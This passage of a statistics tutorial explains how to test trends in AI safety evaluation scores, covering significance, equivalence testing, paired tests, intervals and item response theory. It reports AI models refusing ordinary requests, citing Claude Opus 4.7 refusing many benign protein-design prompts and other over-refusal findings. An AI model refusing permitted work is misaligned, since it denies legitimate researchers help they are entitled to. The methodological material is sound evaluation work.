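Three releases are enough to run a trend test, but the test has very little power. With one degree of freedom, *t* has to exceed 12.7 to be significant. In our example, refusal rates would have to rise by about 17 points per release for 80% power, which is impossible for a series that starts at 90%.

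With four releases, the result depends on what the evaluator assumes. A rank test uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't assume that scatter follows a normal distribution. If there is no trend and the releases scatter independently, all 24 orders of four scores are equally likely. One is a perfect rise and one is a perfect fall, so even a perfect rise has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. A trend across four releases therefore can't be significant at the 5% level on this test, however many times the evaluator runs each release.

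A perfect rise over five releases gives a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. The invented series doesn't reach this value because its third release scored below its second. Five of the 120 possible orders have at most one pair out of order, and another five are the reverse of these, so the p-value is 10/120, or 0.083 again.

The slope test can reach significance with four releases if the points lie very close to a line. This is possible because the test assumes normally distributed scatter, which can't be checked with only four points. I would treat a significant slope over four releases as a reason to test the fifth, not as an established trend.

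### No significant trend doesn't mean no change

People often report a non-significant slope as evidence that safety has stagnated. In our example, where refusal rates rise by 1.4 points with every release, they would wrongly reach that conclusion 46% of the time.

To show stagnation, an evaluator has to reverse the usual null hypothesis of no trend. *A statistical test to show negligible trend* (Dixon and Pechmann, 2005) recommends an *equivalence test*, whose null hypothesis is that the trend is large enough to matter. The evaluator chooses a margin in advance and claims a negligible trend only if the data rule out slopes beyond it in both directions. For animal populations, the paper proposes a margin equal to a doubling or halving over 20 years. Of the four amphibian populations it tested, only one gave significant evidence of a negligible trend.

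*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* describes two ways to test whether the slope lies within the margins, which always agree. One is to run two one-sided tests, to see whether the slope is significantly above the lower margin and significantly below the upper one. The other is to check that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its own tail.

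Suppose an evaluator treats a change of less than half a point per release as negligible. The 90% interval for the invented series is 1.4 ± 2.35 × 0.462, or 0.31 to 2.49 points per release. Most of that interval is above half a point, so the evaluator can't claim stagnation. The ordinary two-sided test didn't show a trend either, so the result is inconclusive. The same is probably true of many published series.

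In this example, five releases couldn't have shown stagnation even if the estimated slope were zero. With the same scatter, the interval would still extend 1.09 points in each direction, outside the half-point margin. Fitting it inside that margin would take eight releases with four runs each.

Evaluators have to set the margin by judging how large a change matters. A margin of 2 points per release would make it easy to conclude that scores had stagnated, but a rise of 8 points over five releases would also count as no change. Evaluators should publish the margin with their reasons.

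### Did Llama's code security stagnate?

In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues studied whether newer models write more secure code. They tested four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama on 119 programming tasks, with ten attempts per task. Each task has one set of tests to check that the code works and another that attacks the code to check that it is secure.

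Their main measure is the gap between the probability that at least one of ten attempts works and the probability that at least one both works and is secure. A gap of 25 points means that for about a quarter of the tasks, the model can produce working code but no secure version of it. They concluded that the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude, while Llama showed "stagnation".

Their statistical model compares each later version with the first version of its family, treating the tasks as a random sample. GPT and Claude had significantly narrower gaps in all three comparisons. For Llama, the p-values were 0.349, 0.107 and 0.430. They report no test of a slope, no confidence intervals and no equivalence test, so the claim of stagnation rests on three non-significant differences. They are more careful in their discussion than in their abstract, and acknowledge there that the lack of significance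 "prevents drawing firm conclusions".

We can recover approximate intervals from the published figures. For Llama 4, the estimated change since Llama 3 is −1.9 points, and the p-value of 0.430 implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. This gives a 95% interval from about −6.6 to +2.8 points. Llama's gap could therefore have narrowed by more than the 4.7-point change from GPT‑4 Turbo to GPT‑4o, which the study counts as a significant improvement.

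A slope test on the four versions is a test of the process that produces the models rather than of these particular models. The first three columns of figures below are the study's estimates, and we calculated the last two from them.

| Family | Second version vs first (points) | Third vs first (points) | Fourth vs first (points) | Slope per version (points) | p-value of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
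| GPT | −4.7 | −14.4 | −21.6 | −7.5 | 0.008 |
| Claude Sonnet | −4.4 | −5.9 | −12.9 | −4.0 | 0.03 |
| Llama | −2.1 | +3.7 | −1.9 | 0.0 | 0.99 |

Llama's estimated slope is almost exactly zero, but this is not strong evidence of stagnation because the 90% interval runs from −4.3 to +4.3 points per version. An equivalence test could show only that Llama's gap changed by less than 4.3 points per version, and Claude's estimated slope is within that range.

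The evidence for the GPT and Claude trends is also weaker than their p-values suggest. Both families improved with every release, but a rank test on four versions gives p = 0.083 for that pattern.

The data do support the narrower claim that, by the fourth version, Llama's gap had narrowed much less than the other two families' gaps. The difference is 11 points from Claude and almost 20 from GPT, and both differences are significant even under cautious assumptions about the unpublished standard errors. However, this compares particular models, and they weren't equally matched. The study lists the last Llama model at 17 billion parameters and the earlier three at 70 billion.

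Cannavale and colleagues also call the improvement in GPT and Claude "practically marginal", citing a change of about 5 points. That figure fits the early comparisons, but the newest GPT model's gap was 21.6 points narrower than the first one's, which is hard to call marginal when the remaining gap is only 10 points.

Santos de Moura and colleagues followed up with 32 models from seven families, five of them open-weight. They used the same tasks, but made 100 attempts at each and compared three successive stages per family. Every open-weight family had a significantly narrower gap at its newest stage than at its first on at least one of two measures, one based on a single attempt and the other on fifty. They didn't retest Llama, but their results are good evidence against extending the claim of stagnation from Llama to open-weight models in general.

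Their results also show that a short series can easily mislead. On the fifty-attempt measure, the gaps for Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot widened significantly at the middle stage, then narrowed. They suggest that Llama, whose gap was widest at version 3.3, may have followed a similar path.

The later study criticises the earlier one for low power because it made only ten attempts per task, but the extra attempts don't seem to have helped much. The later study's published p-values imply standard errors between about 1.5 and 3.9 points for five of the seven families on the one-attempt measure, compared with 2.2 to 2.4 points for Llama in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the measures and models differ, but it suggests that differences between the 119 tasks were already the main source of uncertainty. Both studies had only three or four versions per family, which is too few to show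 much about the trend within a family, however many attempts are made.

### Low power exaggerates the trends that it finds

Low power also makes significant results less reliable. A short, noisy series reaches significance only if, by chance, the estimated slope is steep or the releases lie unusually close to the fitted line. Evaluators who report only significant trends will therefore tend to overstate the slope and understate its standard error.

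With five releases and four runs each, the expected standard error is about 0.46 points, so a slope typically has to reach 3.18 × 0.46, or almost 1.5 points per release, to be significant. If the true slope is 0.5, most significant estimates will be exaggerated:

| True slope (points per release) | Power (%) | Average slope among significant rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 54 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 1.0 |

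In the second row, the average significant rise is twice as steep as the true one. About 2% of the significant results point in the wrong direction.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a power analysis before an evaluation begins. It cites 2020 work by Card and colleagues showing that comparisons on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, had too little power and exaggerated effect sizes. Trends in safety scores are at least as vulnerable, because one developer may publish results on a dozen benchmarks for the same few releases. If each true slope is 0.5 and the benchmarks scatter independently, one or two of the twelve will typically show a significant trend. Developers are most likely to include those trends in a launch announcement, with estimated slopes about double the true slope.

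If release scatter exaggerated the slope, more runs won't correct it, because the series still contains the same chance highs and lows. The best check is to record the fitted line's prediction for the next release before it comes out, then compare it with that release's score.

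## Tests for refusal rates on a shared set of prompts

So far we have treated refusal rates as ordinary measurements. Some tests also use the facts that a refusal rate comes from counting yes-or-no outcomes and that evaluators usually give every release the same prompts. These tests can be much more sensitive than the slope test, but most of them only show whether these particular releases differ, not whether the developer's models are trending upward.

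### Why percentages need care

The table shows what a refusal rate means on 400 prompts. We explain the last two columns below.

| Refusal rate (%) | Harmful prompts answered | Standard error of one run (points) | Odds of refusal | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | 40 | 1.5 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95 | 20 | 1.1 | 19 | 2.94 |
| 98 | 8 | 0.7 | 49 | 3.89 |
| 99 | 4 | 0.5 | 99 | 4.60 |

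The standard errors shrink as the refusal rate approaches 0% or 100%, whereas the ordinary slope test assumes that all releases scatter equally. This hardly matters for the invented series, which stays between 90% and 96%. In a series that climbs from 50% to 99%, the standard error of the first score would be five times that of the last.

A straight line can also leave the scale. Ours predicts 102.8% for the tenth release.

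Equal percentage-point gains in refusal rate can mean very different changes in the number of failures. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the number of harmful prompts that the model answers, while a rise from 50% to 55% cuts it by only a tenth. A rise from 98% to 99% also halves the number, but on a chart it looks five times smaller than the rise from 90% to 95%.

Percentage points are the natural unit for estimating total harm, because the rise in refusals from 50% to 55% prevents 20 harmful answers per 400 requests, while the rise from 98% to 99% prevents only four. Proportional changes in the rate of harmful answers are better for judging whether a developer keeps improving at the same pace, but they are less reliable when refusals are near 100%. If the judge mislabelled four responses, the apparent halving of harmful answers between 98% and 99% could be an artefact.

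### Log-odds and logistic regression

The *odds* of refusal are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing. A model that refuses 90% of prompts refuses nine for every one it answers, so its odds are 9. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. When a model answers few of the prompts, halving the share it answers roughly doubles the odds, which adds about 0.7 to the log-odds. A rise in the refusal rate from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 and a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, but a rise from 50% to 55% adds only 0.20.

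*Logistic regression* fits a straight line to the log-odds. If *p* is the probability of refusal and *x* is the release number,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bx$$

The program finds the *a* and *b* that make the observed counts most probable. The fitted refusal rate stays between 0% and 100% however large *x* becomes.

Suppose the evaluator had run each invented release only once and got the same percentages, or 360, 372, 364, 380 and 384 refusals out of 400. Logistic regression gives *b* = 0.219. Since *e* to the power of 0.219 is about 1.24, the odds of refusal rise by about 24% per release. The fitted curve rises from 89.9% at the first release to 95.5% at the fifth, and predicts 98.5% for the tenth.

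The standard error of *b* is 0.064, so *b* is 3.44 standard errors from zero and p ≈ 0.0006. The ordinary slope test gave p ≈ 0.056 for the same percentages. The reason for the difference is easiest to see with a simpler test that gives almost the same result as the regression.

### The Cochran–Armitage trend test

The *Cochran–Armitage test* checks whether a proportion rises or falls across ordered groups. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistics program, gives a formula for it. With *r* for the number of refusals, *n* for the number of prompts given to each release and p̄ for the overall refusal rate,

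$$z = \frac{\sum r_i (x_i - \bar{x})}{\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) \sum n_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

The numerator is −2 × 360 − 372 + 0 + 380 + 2 × 384 = 56. The five releases refused 1,860 of 2,000 prompts, so p̄ is 0.93, and the denominator is

$$\sqrt{0.93 \times 0.07 \times 400 \times 10} = \sqrt{260.4} = 16.1$$

This gives *z* = 3.47 and p ≈ 0.0005.

The software's defaults can affect the result. SAS numbers the groups 1, 2, 3 and so on if their labels are text, but uses the labels as the values if they are numbers. If an evaluator entered the version numbers 4, 4.1 and 5, SAS would treat the second gap as nine times as wide as the first.

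### Overdispersion: why the p-values differ a hundredfold

The Cochran–Armitage test treats the 2,000 responses as independent. If they were independent and the releases did not differ, each release's count would follow a binomial distribution with a variance of 400 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 26.04.

We can split the variation between releases into a trend and a remainder. The squared distances of the five counts from their mean of 372 add up to 416, and dividing by the binomial variance of 26.04 gives a chi-squared statistic of 15.98. The trend accounts for *z*², or 12.04, which leaves 3.93 with three degrees of freedom. This remainder is 1.31 per degree of freedom, compared with an expected average of 1 if the releases followed a line and had only binomial noise.

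Counts that vary more than the binomial distribution allows are *overdispersed*. The usual remedy is to divide the trend statistic by the leftover variation per degree of freedom:

$$\frac{12.04}{1.31} = 9.19, \qquad \sqrt{9.19} = 3.03$$

This equals the *t* of the ordinary slope test because the binomial variance appears in both the trend statistic and the leftover, and so cancels. With three degrees of freedom, p is again 0.056.

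Most of the difference between the two p-values, 0.0005 and 0.056, comes from having to estimate the noise from only five releases. The correction of 1.31 lowers the ratio only from 3.47 to 3.03, which would give p ≈ 0.002 if we knew the noise exactly. The p-value of 0.0005 therefore applies to whether these five models differ in the direction of a trend, and 0.056 applies to whether the developer's process has a trend.

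Testing the leftover for significance gives p = 0.27, but the test has little power with three degrees of freedom, so this result is weak evidence that no correction is needed. Giving every release the same prompts also makes overdispersion harder to see, because the binomial formula includes noise from the choice of prompts, and most of that noise affects all the releases alike. With the run noise of 1 point that we assumed earlier, the leftover would average about 0.6 per degree of freedom if the releases didn't scatter at all, which is about half the observed 1.31.

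Larger prompt sets make uncorrected tests more misleading. *Identifying differential expression in multiple SAGE libraries*, a paper on measuring gene activity, gives the variance of an overdispersed count as

$$m\,p(1-p)\,[1 + (m-1)\varphi]$$

Here *m* is the number of observations in a group, and φ measures how much the groups' true rates differ. (This φ is not the correlation between successive releases used earlier.) Our release scatter of 1.37 points corresponds to a φ of about 0.003. Even this small φ multiplies the variance by 2.2 with 400 separate prompts per release, and by 12.5 with 4,000. If the invented releases had the same percentages on 4,000 prompts, the Cochran–Armitage *z* would be 11.0, while the corrected ratio would still be 3.03.

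*Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate* cites a simulation by Ennis and Bi with 10,000 overdispersed datasets. Tests that assumed binomial noise gave false positives 44% of the time instead of 5%.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they compared AI companies. On their biology prompts, the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for other companies'. The 95% interval was 14.6 to 30.3 when they accounted for reusing the same prompts, but 5.7 to 77.6 when they accounted for reusing the same models. They called the wider interval "the honest answer" because they had thousands of responses but only 18 models.

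The same correction works for logistic regression, where it raises the p-value for the invented series from 0.0006 to 0.067. That is close to the 0.046 and 0.056 we got by fitting ordinary lines to the log-odds and the percentages.

### A test that uses only the order of the scores

The rank test we used earlier for short series is the *Mann–Kendall test*. It compares every pair of releases, and its statistic *S* is the number of pairs in which the later release scored higher minus the number in which it scored lower. With *n* releases there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The invented series has ten pairs. Nine of them rise and one falls, from 93% to 91%, so *S* = 8.

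Gilbert's *Statistical Methods for Environmental Pollution Monitoring* (1987) includes an example with the same result, a monitoring station with five measurements and *S* = 8. If there were no trend, the probability of an *S* at least that high would be 0.042, or 0.083 for a two-sided test. Gilbert couldn't reject the hypothesis of no trend at the 5% level but recommended watching the station carefully, which is also good advice for our developer.

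The Mann–Kendall test gives the same p-value for percentages and log-odds, because converting one to the other doesn't change the order of the values. It also works for a trend that flattens out, but it ignores the size of the changes.

Gilbert pairs the test with *Sen's slope*, the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. In our series, Sen's slope is 1.25 points per release, compared with 1.4 for the least-squares line. One badly mismeasured release usually affects Sen's slope less than the least-squares slope.

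The test still assumes that scores vary independently from release to release. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's guide *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, it needs at least four points and is best viewed as exploratory. But four releases can't reach significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test, so five is the practical minimum.

If there are several measurements at each time, Gilbert allows either using the median for each time or comparing all measurements from different times, which would give 160 pairs for our 20 runs. Only the median is suitable for a claim about the developer's process, because comparing all measurements counts repeated runs as if they were extra releases.

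### Comparing releases prompt by prompt

When two releases answer the same prompts, we can compare their results prompt by prompt, not just in total. In single runs, the second invented release refused 372 of the 400 prompts and the third refused 364. If each had been tested on a separate set of 400 prompts, the standard error of the 2-point difference would be 1.9 points and p would be about 0.30.

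*McNemar's test* ignores the prompts on which both releases did the same thing. Let *B* be the number of prompts that only the second release refused, and *C* the number that only the third refused. If the releases were equally likely to refuse overall, disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like tosses of a fair coin. The usual statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(B-C)^2}{B+C}$$

with one degree of freedom. When there are few disagreements, it's better to calculate the probability exactly from the binomial distribution.

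In our example *B* − *C* is always 8, because the totals differ by 8. But the p-value depends on how many disagreements there are:

| Refused only by second release | Refused only by third release | Total disagreements | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 0.039 |
| 14 | 6 | 20 | 0.12 |
| 34 | 26 | 60 | 0.37 |

The last row is close to what we would expect if the two releases failed on unrelated prompts, in which case pairing gives no benefit. When the releases agree on more prompts, the difference between them is less noisy, so the same 8-prompt gap is stronger evidence.

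If two equally good releases disagree on a share *d* of *N* prompts, the variance of the difference between their scores is *d*/*N*. If each release were tested on a separate set of *N* prompts, the variance would be 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, where *p* is their expected score. *When LLMs get significantly worse* gives an example with 50% accuracy and disagreement on 10% of questions, where ignoring the pairing makes the standard error 2.2 times too large. The factor is about the same for two releases that refuse 95% of prompts and disagree on 2%. The paper used the exact test to compare models with compressed or otherwise optimized versions of themselves, and could detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3%.

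The paper recommends removing questions that are unlikely to produce disagreements, because agreement adds no information to the comparison. Its method cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the useful questions. Safety evaluators should be more careful about removing prompts. A prompt that every release so far has refused shows no difference between those releases, but a future release might answer it. Removing such prompts would also make the overall refusal rate meaningless.

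If each prompt is run several times per release, an evaluator can reduce those runs to one result per release, for example by majority vote, and then use McNemar's test. Averaging the runs for each prompt and testing the average difference between releases keeps more information.

*Cochran's Q* extends McNemar's test to three or more releases. Let *k* be the number of releases, *C_j* the number of prompts that release *j* refused, C̄ the average of those counts, and *R_i* the number of releases that refused prompt *i*. Then

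$$Q = \frac{k(k-1)\sum_j (C_j - \bar{C})^2}{\sum_i R_i(k - R_i)}$$

A prompt that all releases refuse, or all answer, adds nothing to the denominator. Suppose all five invented releases answered the same ten prompts, and each of the other 90 failures was on a different prompt. The numerator is 5 × 4 × 416 = 8,320 and the denominator is 90 × 4 = 360, so *Q* = 23.1. With four degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.0001. The unpaired chi-squared statistic of 15.98 gave p ≈ 0.003.

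Shuffling the releases would leave Cochran's *Q* unchanged, so it isn't a trend test. To test for a trend, an evaluator can calculate Σ(*x* − x̄)*y* for each prompt, where *y* is 1 if the release refused and 0 if it didn't, and test whether the average over prompts is zero. In this example, *z* is about 4.3, compared with 3.47 for the Cochran–Armitage test.

Pairing removes noise from the prompts, but this extra precision doesn't affect the test of the developer's process, because the five releases scatter around the line just as much as before.

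### Three Claude Opus releases on 141 biology prompts

RefusalBench is a good example of paired tests on successive releases. Weidener and colleagues, who work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in a set pose the same task but name a different target. The benign version names an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version one from an even more tightly controlled organism or a toxin. ("Dual-use" means that the research could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.)

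The researchers tested 19 models in May 2026, with five trials per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Three language models judged most of the responses by majority vote, and no judge rated a model from its own company. Before testing any models, the researchers registered a plan to compare Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 with Cochran's Q, followed by McNemar's test on each pair. They also specified in advance how they would interpret a rise, a fall or a mixed result.

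| Prompts | Opus 4.5 refused (%) | Opus 4.6 refused (%) | Opus 4.7 refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9 | 33.3 | 76.6 |
| Borderline | 91.9 | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| Dual-use | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 75.0 | 75.0 | 90.9 |

*Q* was 212 with two degrees of freedom, so chance differences between trials can't explain the results. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were indistinguishable, disagreeing on six of 703 matched trials, three in each direction. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 112 trials changed to a refusal and one changed the other way.

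These tests treat the five trials of each prompt as independent, but they clearly aren't. Going by the majority of each prompt's five trials, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered. Those 23 prompts account for 115 trials, so the 112 changes are mostly the same 23 prompts counted repeatedly.

The conclusion still holds when we compare individual prompts. There were 23 new refusals and no reversals, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.0000002. The 23 prompts are still not quite independent, because many pose similar tasks. But they cover seven of the benchmark's eight task types, all seven changed in the same direction, and counting each type only once still gives p = 0.016.

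Twenty-one of the 23 new refusals were of benign prompts. The refusal rate for dual-use prompts was already 100%. Weidener and colleagues called the change a "calibration regression" because it made the model less useful to legitimate researchers without a measurable gain in safety. Someone who saw only the overall refusal rate, which rose from 75% to 91%, might have reported an improvement.

The high refusal rate doesn't seem to depend much on the system prompt. The researchers tried four alternative system prompts on a subset of the benchmark, and Opus 4.7 refused between 83% and 100% of the benign prompts under each. They didn't repeat this test for Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

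The absence of a gain in safety is less certain. A model that already refuses every dual-use prompt in a test can't improve its score, even if it would do better on harder prompts. BioTIER, the biology benchmark described earlier, was harder for these models. Figures from Marshall and colleagues imply that Opus 4.5 wrongly answered 37 of the 398 hazardous prompts, Opus 4.6 answered 24 and Opus 4.7 answered 20. The difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 can't be significant. Even if Opus 4.7 had refused four prompts that Opus 4.6 answered, and they had agreed on all the others, McNemar's test would give p = 0.125. The fall from 37 to 24 is more interesting, because RefusalBench found no difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

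BioTIER also supports the finding that Opus 4.7 refuses too much. The model consistently refused 28 of the 144 harmless prompts, more than any other closed-weight model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused 33.

The overall refusal rates of the three Opus releases were 75.0%, 75.0% and 90.9%, so the whole increase came with the third release. A straight line fitted to these rates has an r² of 0.75 and a p-value of 0.33. A Cochran–Armitage test on the trials would give a *z* of about 7.5, even though the increase wasn't steady. We can't infer from either test that Opus 4.8 would refuse still more.

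One possible cause of such a step is a new or stricter filter. Weidener and colleagues found that safety policy was the stated reason for 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's models. They thought this was more consistent with a few standard refusal messages than with case-by-case reasoning, but cautioned that they had measured Anthropic's deployed service as a whole. They also tested all three releases in the same month, so each may have behaved differently at launch.

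### Perfect scores and small prompt sets

RefusalBench includes a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, again with five trials each. Seven models, including all three Opus releases, refused all 75 times. The usual formula for the standard error gives √(1 × 0/75) = 0, so the confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%. That interval is too narrow, because a model that refuses 99% of the time would still have almost an even chance of a perfect score.

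The *Wilson interval* avoids this problem. For each possible true rate, it uses the standard error that would apply if that rate were correct, and includes the rate if the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors. For *n* trials and an observed proportion p̂, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

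For a perfect score, the lower limit simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²). With 75 trials, this is 75/78.84, or 95.1%, the figure Weidener and colleagues report.

But the 75 trials cover only 15 prompts. If a model always treats a given prompt the same way, the 75 trials contain no more information about other prompts of this kind than 15 trials would. The lower limit is then 15/18.84, or about 80%. The Wilson interval avoids a standard error of zero but doesn't correct for repeated trials of the same prompt.

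One of the benchmark's task types has an even smaller sample, with only three different benign prompts. The four Anthropic models refused them 60 times out of 60. The researchers couldn't include this task type in a logistic regression of Anthropic's refusals, because a refusal rate of 100% has infinite log-odds. A single release with a perfect score is less of a problem in a regression on release number, because the other releases still determine the curve.

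Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often different types of interval contained the true score. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, which the *central limit theorem* (CLT) justifies when there is enough data. Even with 100 questions, this interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

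In that simulation, the true scores were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Safety scores are often close to 100%, where the usual interval does worse. If the true refusal rate is 98%, the 95% interval from a 100-prompt evaluation contains it only about 87% of the time. Most of the misses occur because the model refuses all 100 prompts, which happens in 13% of evaluations and gives the interval zero width.

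Bowyer and colleagues found that *bootstrap* intervals, made by resampling the data many times, also contained the true score too rarely. When the score is perfect, every resample is perfect too, so the interval has zero width. Wilson intervals worked well, as did Bayesian intervals that start by treating all true rates as equally likely. For 75 refusals in 75 independent trials, the Bayesian interval runs from 95.3% to 99.97%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

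To compare two models on a small shared prompt set, they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for both models answering the same prompts. When questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals at every sample size. They agree that the usual formula works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but deliberately don't specify how many questions are enough.

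### Which test to use

| Data | Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| One result per prompt for two releases, same prompts | Do these two releases differ? | McNemar's test, in its exact form if there are few disagreements |
| One result per prompt for three or more releases, same prompts | Do any of these releases differ? | Cochran's Q, then McNemar's test on pairs with a correction for multiple comparisons |
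| Number of refusals per release, separate prompts | Do these releases' refusal rates rise in order? | Cochran–Armitage test or logistic regression |
| Number of refusals for five or more releases | Is the developer's process trending? | Logistic regression corrected for overdispersion, or the slope test on percentages |
| Several runs of each release | Is the developer's process trending? | Slope test on the release means, or a mixed model |
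| One score for each of five or more releases, shape of trend unknown | Do scores tend to rise over successive releases? | Mann–Kendall test, with Sen's slope |
| A small prompt set or a score near 100%, one release | How low could the true refusal rate be? | Wilson or Bayesian interval, based on the number of different prompts |

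## Significant trends that are not improvements in safety

A rise in refusal rate over many releases can pass every test in the previous sections and still be poor evidence that models have become safer. More data doesn't help if newer releases score higher for some other reason, such as easier prompts.

### When the test changes between releases

Suppose six releases are equally safe, but an evaluator tests the first three on an old prompt set and the last three on a revised one. Each of the first three refuses 91% of the prompts, and each of the last three refuses 95%. The fitted slope is 1.03 points per release and p is 0.02, but the revision produced the entire rise. Changing the judge, the temperature, the system prompt or the maximum response length can have the same effect.

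The best check is to run the old releases on the current test. In this example, the old releases would also refuse 95%, and the trend would disappear. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations defines a comparison as a claim about how models perform "under equivalent conditions".

Evaluators often have good reasons to revise a test. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks have substantial ceiling effects, meaning many models score too close to the maximum to tell apart. Harder prompts fix that, but they make the newest releases look worse than older ones that were not tested on them.

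Sometimes a developer has already withdrawn the old releases, so the evaluator cannot test them on the revised prompt set. If that set keeps 100 of the original 400 prompts, the evaluator can still compare all the releases on those 100. The standard errors will be about twice as large, because the comparison uses only a quarter of the original prompts.

### Putting different prompts on one scale

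*Item response theory* (IRT) also uses the other prompts. It comes from educational testing, where students often take different versions of an exam. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models.

They treat each model as a student, each prompt as an exam question and each safe response as a correct answer. The probability of a safe response is

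$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's *ability*, *b* is the prompt's *difficulty* and *a* is its *discrimination*. A model whose ability equals the prompt's difficulty responds safely half the time, and the discrimination determines how sharply the probability changes around that point. The log-odds of a safe response are *a*(θ − *b*), so this is logistic regression with a separate slope and intercept for each prompt.

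If prompts have a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 2 responds safely to prompts of difficulty 0 about 88% of the time, and to prompts of difficulty −1 about 95% of the time. Replacing the first kind of prompt with the second would raise the model's score by 7 points, even though the model hasn't changed. If we know the difficulties, we get the same ability of 2 from either score.

To compare the difficulty of prompts in the two versions of the test, we need a link between the versions. The formula depends only on the difference θ − *b*, so adding 1 to the ability of every new release and the difficulty of every new prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Without a link, we can't tell from the data whether the new releases are better and face harder prompts, or are equally good and face equally hard ones. Shared prompts provide the link because their difficulty must be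 the same in both versions. A release tested on both versions also works.

The calculation assumes that the shared prompts stay equally hard, which may not be true. If a developer trains on them, they become easier for its new releases only, and the calculation overestimates those releases' ability on all other prompts. An evaluator should check whether the gain on the shared prompts comes from all of them or from a few that suddenly became easy.

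Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per model to each of 5,255 prompts, at temperature zero. Estimating thousands of difficulties and discriminations from fewer than 200 models is risky. They estimated these separately on each half of the models and looked at the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, those prompts kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second half. Adding priors that pulled extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%. An evaluator with a dozen releases should not try to estimate difficulties from scratch.

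The method also makes it cheaper to retest old releases. A prompt that the model refuses 99% of the time gives about a twenty-fifth as much information about its ability as one that it refuses half the time, because the information is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cut the cost by 97% to 99% by always choosing the most informative next prompt, which let them estimate scores on several benchmarks from about ten prompts.

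Tests that short are good for spotting large changes, but not for measuring a gentle slope. Even a fixed 25-prompt test of how readily models refuse had a typical error of 4.7 percentage points. If five releases each had an independent error of that size, the slope would have a standard error of about 1.5 points per release, more than the slope of the invented series.

### Refusing more of everything

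The same study shows why rising scores on several benchmarks may reflect a single change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each of the eight benchmarks, then looked for a smaller number of factors that would explain the correlations between these estimates. A single "safety" factor explained only 47% of the variance between models. Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

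Models that did well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, nearly always did well on SORRY-Bench, a similar benchmark (correlation 0.89). They tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless prompts that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with the other two). A model can therefore score higher on both harmful-request benchmarks just by becoming stricter. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness.

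Averaging the benchmarks still rewards a model for refusing too much, because five of the eight count refusals of harmful requests and only one counts answers to harmless requests. On a plain average of those six, a model that refused everything would score 83%, ahead of a model that handled 80% of both kinds of request correctly.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, is designed to avoid this. It draws on five evaluations, one of which tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests about the same types of harm that it answers. It gives refusals more weight because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

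The choice of weight can determine whether a series rises or falls. Suppose the invented releases' refusal rate rose from 90% to 96% while the share of harmless prompts they answered fell from 97% to 82%.

| Weight on refusing harmful prompts | First release | Last release | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 93.50 | 89.00 | −4.50 |
| 2/3 | 92.33 | 91.33 | −1.00 |
| 3/4 | 91.75 | 92.50 | +0.75 |
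| 1 | 90.00 | 96.00 | +6.00 |

The combined score rises only if the weight on refusals is above about 71%. The right weight depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal, which cannot be determined statistically. A developer can report both rates alongside the combined score so that readers can apply their own weights.

We can also ask whether a model has become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, or has only become stricter. Psychologists who study perception separate the two with a measure called *d′* (d-prime):

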